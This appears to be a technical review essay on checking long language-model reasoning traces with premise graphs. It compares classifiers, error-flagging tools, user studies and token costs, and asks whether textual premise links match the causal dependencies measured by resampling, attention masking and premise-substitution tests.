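*LCoT-GV* (Jaulmes and Alam, 2026) builds its graphs without a large language model. A script cuts each trace at eight common cue words, such as "Wait" and "So". A small model trained to recognize entailment and contradiction then compares each new step with recent text from earlier branches. The program links the step to up to three earlier steps that seem to entail it and up to two that seem to contradict it. A graph attention network, which passes information along the links, then predicts whether the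 final answer is right.

Jaulmes and Alam trained and tested this on 8,000 traces from three reasoning models, half of which had right answers. The table gives the average accuracy for the two models with published baselines. LCoT2Tree is the tree method described earlier. The last column gives results when the text of each step is replaced with structural features, such as the step's position and number of parents.

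| Benchmark | Length alone | LCoT2Tree | LCoT-GV | LCoT-GV, structure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 75.0% | 79.2% | 70.3% | 50.0% |
| GPQA | 64.6% | 69.5% | 78.3% | 54.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 79.9% | 81.1% | 88.8% | 66.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.0% | 72.5% | 68.9% | 45.5% |

LCoT-GV does well on science and code, but on MATH it does worse than length alone. Jaulmes and Alam suggest that the entailment model handles mathematical language poorly. They report an overall lead of 1.9 points over LCoT2Tree, but LCoT2Tree's published averages don't match its four scores. A plain average of those scores cuts the lead to 1.0 point. The test set has only about 130 traces for each model and benchmark, so even differences of several points are uncertain.

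The last column shows that without the text, accuracy is close to guessing except on code, so most of the predictive power comes from the text of the steps. Jaulmes and Alam don't report a version with the text but no links, which would have shown how much the graph adds.

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* reports a better result from structure. Its method, CoT2Graph, gives the classifier only the positions and connections of the steps and the type and strength of each link, without any text. On GPQA traces from three small reasoning models, it predicted 64.8% to 70.5% of outcomes correctly, compared with 62.9% to 68.2% for LCoT2Tree and 57.6% to 65.9% for length alone. CoT2Graph was the most accurate for every model, but by only about two points, and GPQA has just a few hundred questions.

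The two papers may be compatible on structure. CoT2Graph has a language model label every pair of steps, so each link already reflects the model's judgement of what the text means, while LCoT-GV's structural features are much cruder.

A weak prediction can still be useful for choosing among several attempts. On 600 MMLU-Pro questions, a 7-billion-parameter model was right 43.2% of the time on average. Using CoT2Graph to choose one of five attempts raised this to 54.5%, 2.9 points above the best selection method without a graph. Combining CoT2Graph with a measure of the model's uncertainty gave 56.1%. A perfect selector would have reached 68.3%.

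### Finding the wrong step is a different problem

The same paper also tried to classify individual steps. A network given only the graph identified 66.5% of the redundant steps, but only 7.9% of hallucinated steps and 7.0% of partly hallucinated ones. The paper uses "hallucination" to mean an error within a step, such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim. The low rates aren't surprising, because a wrong number inside a step can leave the graph unchanged.

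CoT2Graph can show which steps influenced its prediction. In traces with wrong answers, these were often middle steps that combined many earlier results, while in traces with right answers they were mostly early plans. The paper warns that these influence scores explain the classifier, not the language model, and don't establish that the highlighted steps caused the failure. Steps that combine many results may simply be common in hard problems.

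*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* uses graphs to compare the quality of two traces that both reach the right answer. A language model selects the parents of each step, and the method makes two shorter versions of each trace. One summarizes its overall structure, and the other keeps the main path from the question to the answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 compares the two traces on efficiency and soundness, overall and step by step. A smaller model, the Thinking Reward Model, learns to reproduce these preferences from 103,000 pairs.

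On about 1,500 further pairs, the trained model agreed with the graph-based preferences 88.6% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2, given a plain prompt to compare the raw traces, agreed 78.6% of the time. This gap is weaker evidence for graphs than it seems, because the graph pipeline produced both the training and test labels, and the comparison counts every tie as a mistake. DeepSeek-V3.2 declared 232 ties. Counting half of them as agreements raises its score to 86.3%, and when it picked a winner, it agreed with the graph-based preference 93% of the time.

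The paper has better evidence that the preferences are useful. When the reward model chose among 16 attempts by Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 44.7% to 64.0%. Adding its scores to an ordinary reward for right answers during training improved Llama 3.1 8B from 27.9% to 31.8% on science and general reasoning, and from 20.4% to 24.2% on mathematics. These gains show that the reward model can recognize promising traces, but not that it can locate a faulty step. The main experiments also don't include a reward model trained on preferences made without graphs.

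### Is it better to flag too much?

ReasonDiag, which combines PARC's premise links with web searches and a logic solver, tries to find the faulty steps. On average across the 13 long traces in its test, it found more errors than a simple GPT-5 prompt but also raised more false alarms. Chen and colleagues also tried a second GPT-5 prompt.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, simple yes-or-no prompt | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
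| GPT-5, adapted DeltaBench prompt | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ReasonDiag | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

The two prompts score 0.47 and 0.04 with the same model, so a comparison with "GPT-5" depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Chen and colleagues adapted the second prompt from one designed for whole sections, which may explain its low score on sentences.

They argue that recall should matter more than precision here, because a missed error leaves the user either trusting faulty reasoning or searching the entire trace, while a false alarm only adds one more item to check on a much shorter list. They also cite earlier research suggesting that people prefer high recall in AI systems.

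The argument depends on the list of flagged sentences being short, and the results for individual traces show that it often isn't. For one trace of 154 sentences, the published precision and recall imply that it contains seven errors. The simple prompt flagged nine sentences and found five of the errors. ReasonDiag found all seven but must have flagged about 130 sentences, so a user would have to check most of the trace to find the other two.

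Another trace has 132 sentences and, by the same reasoning, 14 errors. A user would have to check about 100 flagged sentences to find seven of them with ReasonDiag, but fewer than 60 to find 12 with the simple prompt.

ReasonDiag did better on recall in some other traces. In one with 56 sentences, it found 87% of the errors at a precision of 0.60, while the simple prompt found 47% at 0.88. Many users would accept the lower precision to find more errors. Overall, ReasonDiag had higher recall on seven traces, the same on three and lower on three.

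Chen and colleagues partly answer the problem of long lists. Of the false alarms, 44.48% were propagated errors, which ReasonDiag flagged because it had wrongly rejected an earlier step. In one trace, the model correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. ReasonDiag's web search found a related but different claim, which it treated as a refutation, and it flagged 18 steps in a row. A user who follows the links back to that one step can dismiss all 18 flags.

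If users could dismiss all such false alarms without effort, ReasonDiag's precision would rise to roughly 0.44, about the same as the simple prompt's, and its recall would still be higher. That would be a reasonable argument for the tool. But to dismiss a false alarm, the user has to recognize that the original step was right, which may require knowing the mathematics.

The test also doesn't show whether ReasonDiag finds the errors that affect the answer. The annotators marked every error they noticed, including those the model later corrected, and recall counts them all equally. If these traces resemble ReasoningFlow's, most of the errors had no effect on the answer. A score for only the errors with a path to the answer would be more informative, and ReasonDiag already has the links needed to compute it.

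### Do the links help people?

ReasonDiag's interface lets a user start from the answer and work backwards. One view shows the trace as a line of steps, with red arcs from errors to the later steps they affect. Another groups the steps into summarized sections and shows their premise links. Clicking a flagged step brings up its premises or the evidence from the web search.

Chen and colleagues interviewed 16 people from a local university after they used it on two traces. One participant, a mathematics student, examined a 97-step solution to an arithmetic puzzle. She selected the final answer, followed the red path back and found where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. In the other trace, about a baseball player's statistics, a machine learning student noticed that the model first gave a figure with "but I'm not sure" and later used it as if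 it were certain. The links helped him see that the trace contained no new evidence in between.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the tool an average of 6.25 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct. The displays of the links scored lower, with 5.44 for the view of how errors spread and 5.81 for the view of premises, and participants disagreed more about them than about the rest of the design. When many steps depended on one step, the lines became crowded, and one participant found it "impossible to tell which node connects to which". Another said that explaining an error still took a fair amount of reasoning after the tool had located it.

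The ratings are weak evidence that people check better with ReasonDiag, since people can like an interface without finding more errors with it. Every participant used the tool after a guided introduction, nobody did the same tasks with plain text, and the published results don't include accuracy or completion times.

An earlier experiment, which Chen and colleagues cite, does have a control group. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, 2025) randomly assigned undergraduates to see solutions to GSM8K problems in one of four formats. They analysed data from 125 students, after excluding four who worked unusually fast or slowly. Each student saw ten solutions of four to seven steps, judged whether each was right and, if not, named the wrong step. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, each of a different kind.

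The control group read ordinary text. The other three interfaces put the problem and a short summary beside the solution and gave each variable its own colour. One showed the solution as text, one step at a time, another as lines of code, and the third, iGraph, as a graph with quantities as nodes and the operations connecting them as links.

| Interface | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
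|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| iGraph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive interfaces beat ordinary text on both measures of accuracy, and the differences were statistically significant. No two interfaces differed significantly in time taken. The graph group was about 10% faster than the control group, but individual times varied too much to draw a conclusion.

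The column of verdicts is hard to interpret because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. Each student also saw only one sound solution, so we learn very little about false alarms. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced set of 18 solutions would have tired the participants. Naming the wrong step is a better test, because students can't succeed at it just by calling every solution wrong.

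The paper also reports the same overall test result for verdicts, for locating errors and for time. Three different measures would almost never match by chance, so at least some of these figures are probably copying mistakes. The separate comparisons with ordinary text have their own values.

No comparison in the study isolates the effect of the links. iGraph also differs from ordinary text in its summary, colours, layout and step-by-step controls. Interactive text shares most of those features, so it is the fairest comparison. iGraph's lead over interactive text is smaller, at 5.0 points for verdicts and 5.9 for locating errors, and Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in verdicts among the three interactive interfaces. Even this comparison combines the effect of the links with that of replacing sentences with a diagram.

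Most of the improvement in locating errors appeared without the graph. Interactive text was already 13.2 points better than ordinary text, which suggests that colours, summaries and smaller portions helped a good deal. A direct test of premise links would give everyone the same interface and hide the links from half of them. It would also need longer solutions, because a graph of seven steps is easy to read, but ReasonDiag's users complained about tangled lines in traces of around a hundred steps.

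## Is checking with premise links cheaper?

Premise links can make it much cheaper to check a long trace step by step, but only if producing the links costs little. The earlier counts of statements exclude that cost, the checker's replies, and any discounts providers give on repeated text.

Providers usually charge by the *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose the question has q tokens, the trace has n steps of L tokens each, and each step relies on the question and d earlier steps.

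- **Whole-chain checking** reads the question and every step once, which takes q + nL tokens.
- **Prefix checking** reads the question n times. It reads one step in the first call, two in the second and n in the last, or n(n + 1)/2 steps altogether. The total is nq + Ln(n + 1)/2.
- **Premise-only checking** reads the question, the step and its d premises in each of n calls, which takes n(q + (d + 1)L).

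With a question of 100 tokens and two premises per step, the totals are:

| Trace | Whole-chain | Prefix | Premise-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps of 50 tokens | 1,100 | 12,500 | 5,000 |
| 450 steps of 30 tokens | 13,600 | 3,089,250 | 85,500 |

The second, longer trace is about the length of QwQ-32B's average trace on AIME. Prefix checking requires processing 2.5 times as much text as premise-only checking on the short trace and 36 times as much on the long one. Whole-chain checking requires by far the least. On the long trace, one premise-only pass processes as much text as six whole-chain passes.

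### Finding the links can use up the saving

With PARC's aggregative mapping, the model reads the same text as a prefix checker, so finding the links in the long trace takes 3.09 million tokens before any checking starts. Mukherjee and colleagues then check each step with two calls, one for arithmetic and one for logic. In total, the model would read about 3.19 million tokens for the long trace, 3% more than with prefix checking, and 18,500 for the short trace, 48% more.

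Pairwise mapping is worse because it needs one query for each pair of steps, which comes to 190 queries for the short trace and 101,025 for the long one. Even if each query contained only its two steps, the long trace would require about 6.1 million tokens.

ReasoningFlow's token use is close to what the formula predicts. Lee and colleagues made one link-finding query per step. Their first pass, over all 1,260 traces, used 442 million input tokens and 12.3 million output tokens. The second pass, over the 289 traces where the first had failed, used 754 million input tokens and 5.2 million output tokens. The second pass averaged 2.6 million input tokens per trace, including those used to split and label the steps. Lee and colleagues call the pipeline "costly" and say they put quality ahead of expense.

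A model could instead read the trace once and list every link in one response. Lee and colleagues considered this but chose separate queries to keep each response short and improve the annotations.

Finding the links is easier to justify if several checks use them. Two rounds of prefix checking on the long trace, perhaps with a different checker in the second, would require reading 6.18 million tokens. Finding the links once and then running two premise-only rounds would require reading 3.26 million.

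*Grounded Continuation* (2026) gives figures for reusing dependency links, though in conversations and not reasoning traces. It maps which statements depend on which, then uses the map to answer later queries without resending the conversation. Building the map took 96,600 tokens for a conversation of about 6,000 tokens and 494,700 for one of about 32,000. The paper estimates that it takes about 16 queries in the shorter conversation, and 15 in the longer one, for the tokens saved to equal those used to build the map.

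In both cases, building the map took about 16 tokens per token of conversation. At that rate, finding the links in the 450-step trace would take roughly 220,000 tokens instead of 3.09 million. Links in mathematical reasoning may be harder to find, but this suggests that a parser doesn't need to reread everything at every step.

### Caching and the checker's replies

A provider can *cache* the start of a prompt, storing the computation done on it and reusing it when another prompt starts with the same text. Caching suits prefix checking very well because each call can begin with everything in the previous one. Premise-only calls share the question and instructions, but their premises differ.

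If a cached token cost a tenth as much as a new one, prefix checking would be cheaper on the short trace. It would cost as much as reading 2,240 new tokens, compared with 3,290 for premise-only checking. Prefix checking is cheaper on that trace as long as cached tokens cost less than about 21% of the normal price, but on the long trace they would have to cost less than 1% for it to be cheaper.

The checker's replies also cost money. With the Gemini models that Lee and colleagues used, a written token cost six times as much as a newly read one. The table adds these costs one at a time, using the price of one newly read token as the unit. It assumes that the premise links are already available.

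| Costs included | 20 steps, prefix | 20 steps, premise-only | 450 steps, prefix | 450 steps, premise-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading without caching | 12,500 | 5,000 | 3,089,250 | 85,500 |
| Reading with caching | 2,240 | 3,290 | 321,165 | 45,090 |
| Reading with caching, plus 100 written tokens per step | 14,240 | 15,290 | 591,165 | 315,090 |

On the long trace, prefix checking drops from 36 times the cost of premise-only checking to less than twice the cost. Recovering the links aggregatively would add at least 321,165 to the cost of premise-only checking, even with caching, and make premise-only checking the more expensive method again. If the checker wrote 1,000 tokens about each step, the two methods would cost within about 10% of each other, even if recovering the links cost nothing.

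The exact figures depend on the assumed discount and reply length. A checker that answers only "yes" or "no" would keep most of the sevenfold advantage in the second row.

Citing premises during generation takes far fewer tokens than recovering them. A citation such as "(by #6 #7)" might take eight tokens, which would add 3,600 written tokens to the long trace, or 21,600 in the table's units. Natural Program's numbered copy of the question would add a little more. But reasoning models mostly did not follow formatting instructions for their traces. Citations are easiest to get in short write-ups, where prefix checking already takes few tokens.

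### Votes and samples multiply the calls

With 10 chains of 20 steps per question and three votes per step, Natural Program would need 600 checking calls per question. Ten votes per step would raise this to 2,000, but when Ling and colleagues tried extra votes on AddSub, the verdicts improved only slightly.

Checks that partly rely on code can also take a lot of time and resources. Zhong and colleagues name runtime and resource use as a main limitation of VeryTrace. The number of calls it makes grows in proportion to the number of steps, and each round of feedback requires another conversion and check.

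ARES can need many more calls, because it repeats each check with different pools of earlier claims. For a 10-step chain, keeping the sampling error within 0.1 takes 265 samples per step. This falls to 67 for a limit of 0.2, 30 for 0.3 and 17 for 0.4. At the 0.1 limit, the number per step rises slowly with length, to about 455 for a 450-step trace. Even so, the whole trace needs around 205,000 samples.

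When two samples have the same pool, You and colleagues make one call for both. If the checker always answered 0 or 1 and every pool started with all the statements in the question, the pools would never differ and one call per step would be enough. In practice, ARES made between 3% (on five-step ClaimTrees chains) and 31% (on DeltaBench) of the theoretical number of calls. The 3% comes to about seven calls per step.

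You and colleagues also measured macro-F1 with fewer samples, using GPT-4o-mini. The sample counts below are for a 10-step chain.

| Samples per step | PRMBench | DeltaBench | ClaimTrees, 10 steps | CaptainCookRecipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 265 | 0.640 | 0.708 | 0.931 | 0.633 |
| 67 | 0.599 | 0.697 | 0.926 | 0.631 |
| 30 | 0.582 | 0.694 | 0.919 | 0.621 |
| 17 | 0.595 | 0.687 | 0.922 | 0.640 |

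ARES does about as well with 17 samples as with 265 on the two synthetic datasets, ClaimTrees and CaptainCookRecipes. On the other two datasets, using fewer samples removes all or nearly all of its small lead over prefix checking, which makes one call per step. The extra calls are worthwhile when errors propagate a long way, but their value is much less clear on the more natural chains in the other two datasets.

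### Checking fewer steps

A checker can read fewer tokens without premise links simply by judging larger units. If a prefix checker judged the 450-step trace in 45 blocks of 10 steps, it would read 315,000 tokens, about a tenth as many as when it judges each step separately. Fang and colleagues also save calls by stopping at the first rejected block. This is less useful for reasoning models, because most errors in their traces are not used by later steps, and the checker would probably stop at a harmless one.

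With premise links, a checker can start at the answer and check only its ancestors, the steps that the answer relies on directly or indirectly. In Ana's corrected trace, the checker would skip the wrong product and the wrong total. The parser can also work backwards, finding the answer's premises and then their premises, without making queries for the other steps.

If the answer depended, directly or indirectly, on 150 of the 450 steps, premise-only checking would read 28,500 tokens. Finding the links would take about a million tokens if those steps were spread evenly through the trace. Some evidence suggests that the saving would grow with trace length. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), longer traces had more checking relative to the part that supported the solution (correlation 0.53), and the extra tokens tended to go to checks and side work.

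Again, a missing link could leave a whole branch of faulty steps unchecked, a risk that prefix checking doesn't have.

Lee and colleagues suggest training a small parser on their annotated traces, which would reduce the cost of finding the links. If the parser cost a twentieth as much per token as the checker, finding the links in the long trace without caching would cost as much as running the checker on about 154,000 tokens. Adding premise-only checking would bring the total to 240,000, compared with 3.09 million for uncached prefix checking.

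Jaulmes and Alam already use a small local model to avoid repeated calls to a large one, but they predict whether an answer is right, which doesn't require accurate premise sets. Small general-purpose models look risky for finding premise links, given how many Qwen 2.5 7B missed in PARC's short chains.

Checking can take less work even without premise links. Lee and colleagues point out that step labels alone can separate reasoning from reflections, and their pipeline labels all the steps of a trace together. A checker could use these labels to skip the plans and reflections.

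### Checking only where traces disagree

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Voting*, use several traces to decide what to check. Their method, DDRG, samples three traces for a question and takes a vote on the answer, with ties going to the earliest trace. It then does the following:

1. The model that wrote the traces turns each one into a graph of at most 20 quoted claims.
2. It matches claims about the same thing and lists the conflicts between them.
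3. A larger model checks up to three conflicts. It sees the question, the two claims and their premises, but not the traces' final answers, and must work out the disputed fact for itself.
4. If it refutes a claim that the winning answer relies on, and its verdicts favour a single other answer, the first model writes a new solution. Otherwise, the original vote stands.

In one problem, 30 bees leave a hive, 15 return and another 60 leave. All the bees still outside then come back. The three traces gave 90, 15 and 75, and the tie went to 90. DDRG found the conflict between 30 + 60 = 90 and 15 + 60 = 75. The checker found that 15 bees had already returned, and the new solution gave the correct answer of 75.

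With Qwen2.5-7B, DDRG made 3,869 checks for 4,868 questions, or about 0.8 per question. Judging every step of three 10-step traces would take 30 calls per question. However, DDRG also makes three calls per question to build the graphs, one to match claims and one to list conflicts, so most of its extra calls are for deciding what to check.

Averaged over five benchmarks, DDRG was slightly more accurate than a vote over the same three traces, scoring 72.74% against 72.09% with Qwen and 66.58% against 66.17% with Llama 3.1 8B. With Qwen, it corrected 63 answers and changed 29 correct answers to wrong ones.

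It isn't clear whether the graphs helped, because the scores were far too close to rank the methods. Out of 160 test questions, the plain vote got 116 right, a version without graph links 117, and the full method 118. A version that kept the graphs but also acted on errors outside the winning answer's support got 119.

Traces can also contain the same mistake. In about two-thirds of the questions where Qwen's vote was wrong, none of the three traces reached the right answer. DDRG corrected only three of those 864 cases, compared with 60 of the 442 where at least one trace was right.

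A more exhaustive method did worse than DDRG in the same experiments. Liu and colleagues adapted GoV to check up to 12 paragraphs of one solution and repair the first error found. Qwen's accuracy was 69.20% with this method and 71.56% with a single unchecked chain. But Qwen checked its own solutions here, while DDRG used a 30-billion-parameter model as the checker, so the comparison doesn't show that selecting which steps to check caused the difference.

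DDRG used an average of about 41 GPU-seconds per question, including sampling the traces. Its checker ran without prefix caching. Liu and colleagues make no claim of greater efficiency, because they measured the other methods' times on a different basis. They also don't compare DDRG with a vote over more traces using the same total compute, which would be the obvious alternative.

### Accuracy at the same cost

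None of these experiments compares premise-only checking with whole-chain checking using the same total compute. PARC used up to three model calls per step to get its accuracy gains, one for the links and two for the checks, while its prefix baseline used one. A fairer test would give the baseline three votes per step, or let it check arithmetic and logic separately.

Natural Program provides the best evidence that premise-only checking can both use less compute and be more accurate. When Ling and colleagues included only the cited premises in each call, GPT-3.5 processed less text and judged the chains more accurately. The chains already contained premise links, so no compute was needed to recover them. This test is worth repeating on a current model.

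*NCV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures both accuracy and computation, though for a form of prefix checking. It splits each step into simple claims and checks each claim against the question and all the claims accepted so far. The checker gives three verdicts per claim, each at most four tokens long. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B on *ProcessBench*, with F1 averaged over the benchmark's four parts.

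| Method | F1 | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-chain, one reply | 45.2 | 177.4 |
| Whole-chain, eight votes | 49.3 | 1,619.2 |
| NCV, three short verdicts per claim | 61.4 | 28.1 |

The paper presents this as a 6- to 58-fold saving in tokens. But 28 tokens would barely cover a short question, so the counts can only be for tokens the model writes. Reading all the earlier claims at every call takes far more. Adding these replies to the 20-step example above gives roughly 2,200 tokens for one whole-chain check, 2,400 for NCV with caching, and 12,700 for NCV without it. NCV does write fewer tokens, but whether the whole check is cheaper depends on caching.

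The accuracy gain also varies between models. With Llama 3.3 70B, NCV and eight whole-chain votes both averaged 58.0, and with Qwen2.5-72B NCV led by only about two points. For the 32B model, Zhang and colleagues' tables are inconsistent about whether 69.0 is the score for the short verdicts or for a version that writes out its reasoning. Even with the lower figure of 61.4, NCV leads eight whole-chain votes by 12 points. For that model, at least, judging small pieces separately was a much better use of extra calls than rereading the whole solution, and it didn't require premise links.

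## Do the links show what the model relied on?

A premise link can mean that a step follows from its premises and needs this one, which is *textual dependence*. It can also mean that the premise caused the model to write the step, which is *causal dependence*. The links in Natural Program, PARC and ReasoningFlow describe textual dependence.

Either kind of dependence can hold without the other. Suppose a model writes that Ana's pens cost 12 dollars, her notebooks cost 10 and the total is 22. The total follows from the two subtotals. But if the model had seen this problem in training and remembered the total, it might write 22 even after someone changed the 12 to 13. Suppose instead that the trace opens with "Let me start with the notebooks" and the model then works out what they cost. Without that opening, it would have started with the pens. The opening sentence caused the model to calculate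 the cost of the notebooks next, but that cost doesn't follow from the opening sentence.

Checking a written argument requires only textual dependence. The validity of a proof doesn't depend on how its author came up with it, and a checker should accept a total that follows from the subtotals even if the model remembered it instead of adding them. Causal dependence matters to someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer, perhaps to predict what it will do on another question or to find out whether it used something it didn't mention.

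### Deleting a sentence

A simple test of causal dependence is to delete one sentence from a trace and have the model regenerate a later one. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, did this with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on 15 GSM8K problems. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random variation couldn't explain a change.

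Levy and colleagues then gave 80 people 50 multiple-choice questions about these traces. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which changed the target when deleted. Participants also saw what the model wrote in place of the target. They picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option repeats the 60-metre figure from the problem, and a parser looking for premises would probably choose it. The correct option is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began "So first, maybe I should find" and continued differently.

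The 29% shows that people are bad at predicting which deletions redirect a trace, but it doesn't show that they misread the argument, so it is weaker evidence against premise links than it looks. Deleting the sentence with the 60 metres probably changed nothing because the figure was still in the question. Deleting the filler changed what the model wrote next, but the model may still have stated the sprint length a sentence later. The test also has to leave out the sentence just before the target, where many premises are, because a model that loses its last sentence will write it again.

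### Thought Anchors: resampling

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) look beyond the next sentence. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, on 10 MATH problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

To measure how much a sentence affects the answer, they *resample* the rest of the trace:

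1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, let the model finish it 100 times, and record the answers.
2. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model finish it another 100 times.
3. From the second set, keep only the runs where the replacement sentence has a different meaning.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets of answers are.

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. If P(a) is the share of runs that give answer a without the sentence, and Q(a) is the share with it, then:

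D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)), summed over all answers a

Suppose 80% of runs reach the right answer with the sentence and 30% without it, and all the other runs give the same wrong answer. The divergence is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

Bogdan and colleagues use the same runs to measure how one sentence affects a later one. They calculate the share of runs containing something close to the later sentence when the earlier one is present, and subtract the corresponding share when the earlier one is absent. In a problem about printing page numbers, the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made the model 32 percentage points more likely to go back through its steps.

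The most important sentences depend on the measure:

| Measure | What the researchers do | Highest-scoring sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Stop the trace before and after the sentence and make the model answer at once | Calculations |
| Resampling | Let the model finish freely, with the sentence or a different one | Plans and expressions of doubt |
| Attention | Find the sentences that certain parts of the model focus on later | Plans, doubts and checks |

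Bogdan and colleagues prefer resampling to forced answers, because forced answers don't measure how an early plan affects the result through the calculations it leads to. They call the influential sentences "thought anchors". Many of these wouldn't be premises in PARC's sense, since a plan or a doubt usually contains no claim from which a later step could follow.

Conversely, a calculation can be an essential premise and still have a low resampling score, because the model would have done it anyway. If the model doesn't work out the cost of Ana's pens in one sentence, it will probably do so in the next, and the change will be 28 dollars either way. A low score is therefore no reason to delete a premise link.

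### Thought Anchors: masking

Resampling measures all of one sentence's effect on another, including effects that pass through the sentences in between. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues used *attention masking*. Attention is how a model uses earlier tokens to produce the next one. They blocked all attention to one sentence, kept the text of the trace fixed, and compared the model's probabilities for each later token with the original ones. The score for a pair of sentences is the average logarithm of the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, taken over the tokens of the later sentence.

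The masking and resampling scores correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. The agreement is still weak for deciding whether a particular link is real using either method. They also acknowledge that masking gives the model a kind of input it wasn't trained on, and that an event in a trace can have several sufficient causes.

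In their case study, resampling shows a jump in the model's expected accuracy that forced answers don't show at all. The question is how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. The jump comes at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal. The model later gets 419,430 in decimal and 19 binary digits, notes the conflict with 20, rechecks its work and explains the leading zero.

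The masking scores connect the early decision to recheck the 20 with the much later sentences that state and explain the conflict. In a ReasoningFlow graph, the 20 would probably be an unused error, even though it shaped much of the trace.

### Nearby steps predict the links about as well

Lee and colleagues tested directly whether masking scores match text-level links. They calculated the scores for QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on AIME and GPQA, then used the scores to predict the links in their 2026 ReasoningFlow graphs, which include plans, checks and reflections as well as premises. They left out the larger models, which didn't fit on their hardware.

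The baseline ignored the content of the trace and linked each step to the K steps just before it, for K = 1, 2, 3 and up. Masking scores beat random guessing but were not significantly better than this baseline in any of the four combinations of model and dataset. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the match between the scores and the links comes from distance, because nearby steps tend to have both high scores and real links.

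One possible explanation is that the masking scores are too noisy. They agree only weakly with resampling, the other causal measure. A token's probability can also change because of wording or notation, even when the step's claim stays the same. Long traces repeat premises, so when masking hides one statement of a premise, another is often still visible to the model.

The links could also be wrong. The automatic parser makes many mistakes on links, and its prompt includes a note that sources are usually close to the step. This is generally true, but the note may have led the parser to favour nearby steps and so helped the baseline. Lee and colleagues manually checked 30 of the highest-scoring pairs that had no link in the graph. They found that 23.3% were annotation errors, while in the other 76.7% the two steps had no connection or only an indirect one. So missing links explain some of the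 mismatch but probably not most of it. They didn't check the opposite case, where the graph has a link but the masking score is low.

Lee and colleagues favour the third possibility, that the model's use of the text really does differ from what the text states. The resampling results make this plausible, but the causal measure is too weak for the comparison to establish it. There is also some evidence that models represent the links internally. Lee and colleagues cite *From Chains to DAGs* (Zhong, He and Mesgarani, 2026), in which a classifier trained on a model's internal states recovered premise links in synthetic logic problems. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to write the next step.

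### Changing a premise

A cleaner test changes what a premise says and leaves the rest of the problem intact. *Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) did this with GPT-4o on 50 ProntoQA problems, whose made-up words prevent the model from answering from memory. In a problem with the premises "Alex is a wumpus" and "Every wumpus is a tumpus", for example, a step might conclude that Alex is a tumpus. Nakamura replaces "tumpus" with an invented word throughout the problem and runs the model again. If the step relies on the second premise, its conclusion should now contain the new word. A control rephrases the premise without changing its meaning, to catch steps that react to any change in wording.

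The puzzles come with known proofs, so Nakamura could compare the test's results with the true premises of each step. The test found 82% of the dependencies, and 79% of the dependencies it reported were true. Nearly all the false ones came from random variation in the model's output. Where the premise supplied the word in the step's conclusion, the test found all 150 dependencies. So textual and causal dependence mostly coincide on these simple puzzles.

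Nakamura also reports that in 66% of the problems, GPT-4o gave the right answer but at least one step didn't respond to a premise it needed. The paper labels this "right answer, wrong reasoning", but the figure is evidence of a blind spot in the test, which Nakamura acknowledges, and not of bad reasoning. Every one of these cases involved a premise that introduces the individual, such as "Alex is a wumpus". If "wumpus" changes everywhere, a perfect reasoner will still conclude that Alex is a tumpus, so the step shouldn't change. The figure was 28% in an earlier version, before corrections to the method.

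In 30 cases, a step explicitly referred to a premise but didn't change when the premise did. These cases probably aren't direct evidence of false citations. Since the test detected all 150 dependencies it was suited to detect, they probably involve either the same introductory premises or premises that the step mentioned but didn't need.

A second version of the test changes the word in only one premise. This breaks the chain, which reveals reliance on the introductory premises. It can also change every later step, so Nakamura uses a filter to remove these indirect effects. With both versions and the filter, the test found about 90% of the dependencies, and 76% of the dependencies it reported were real.

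The same choice would arise in a test of Natural Program. Someone could change the cited cost of Ana's pens from 12 dollars to 13 and let the model write the total. If it writes 23, it used the cited number. If it writes 22, it may have ignored the citation and gone back to the prices, or it may have read the 13 and corrected it. Changing the price of a pen in the question as well would stop the step from contradicting the question, but the model could then get 23 from the prices without using the cited step.

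### Citations that come after the answer

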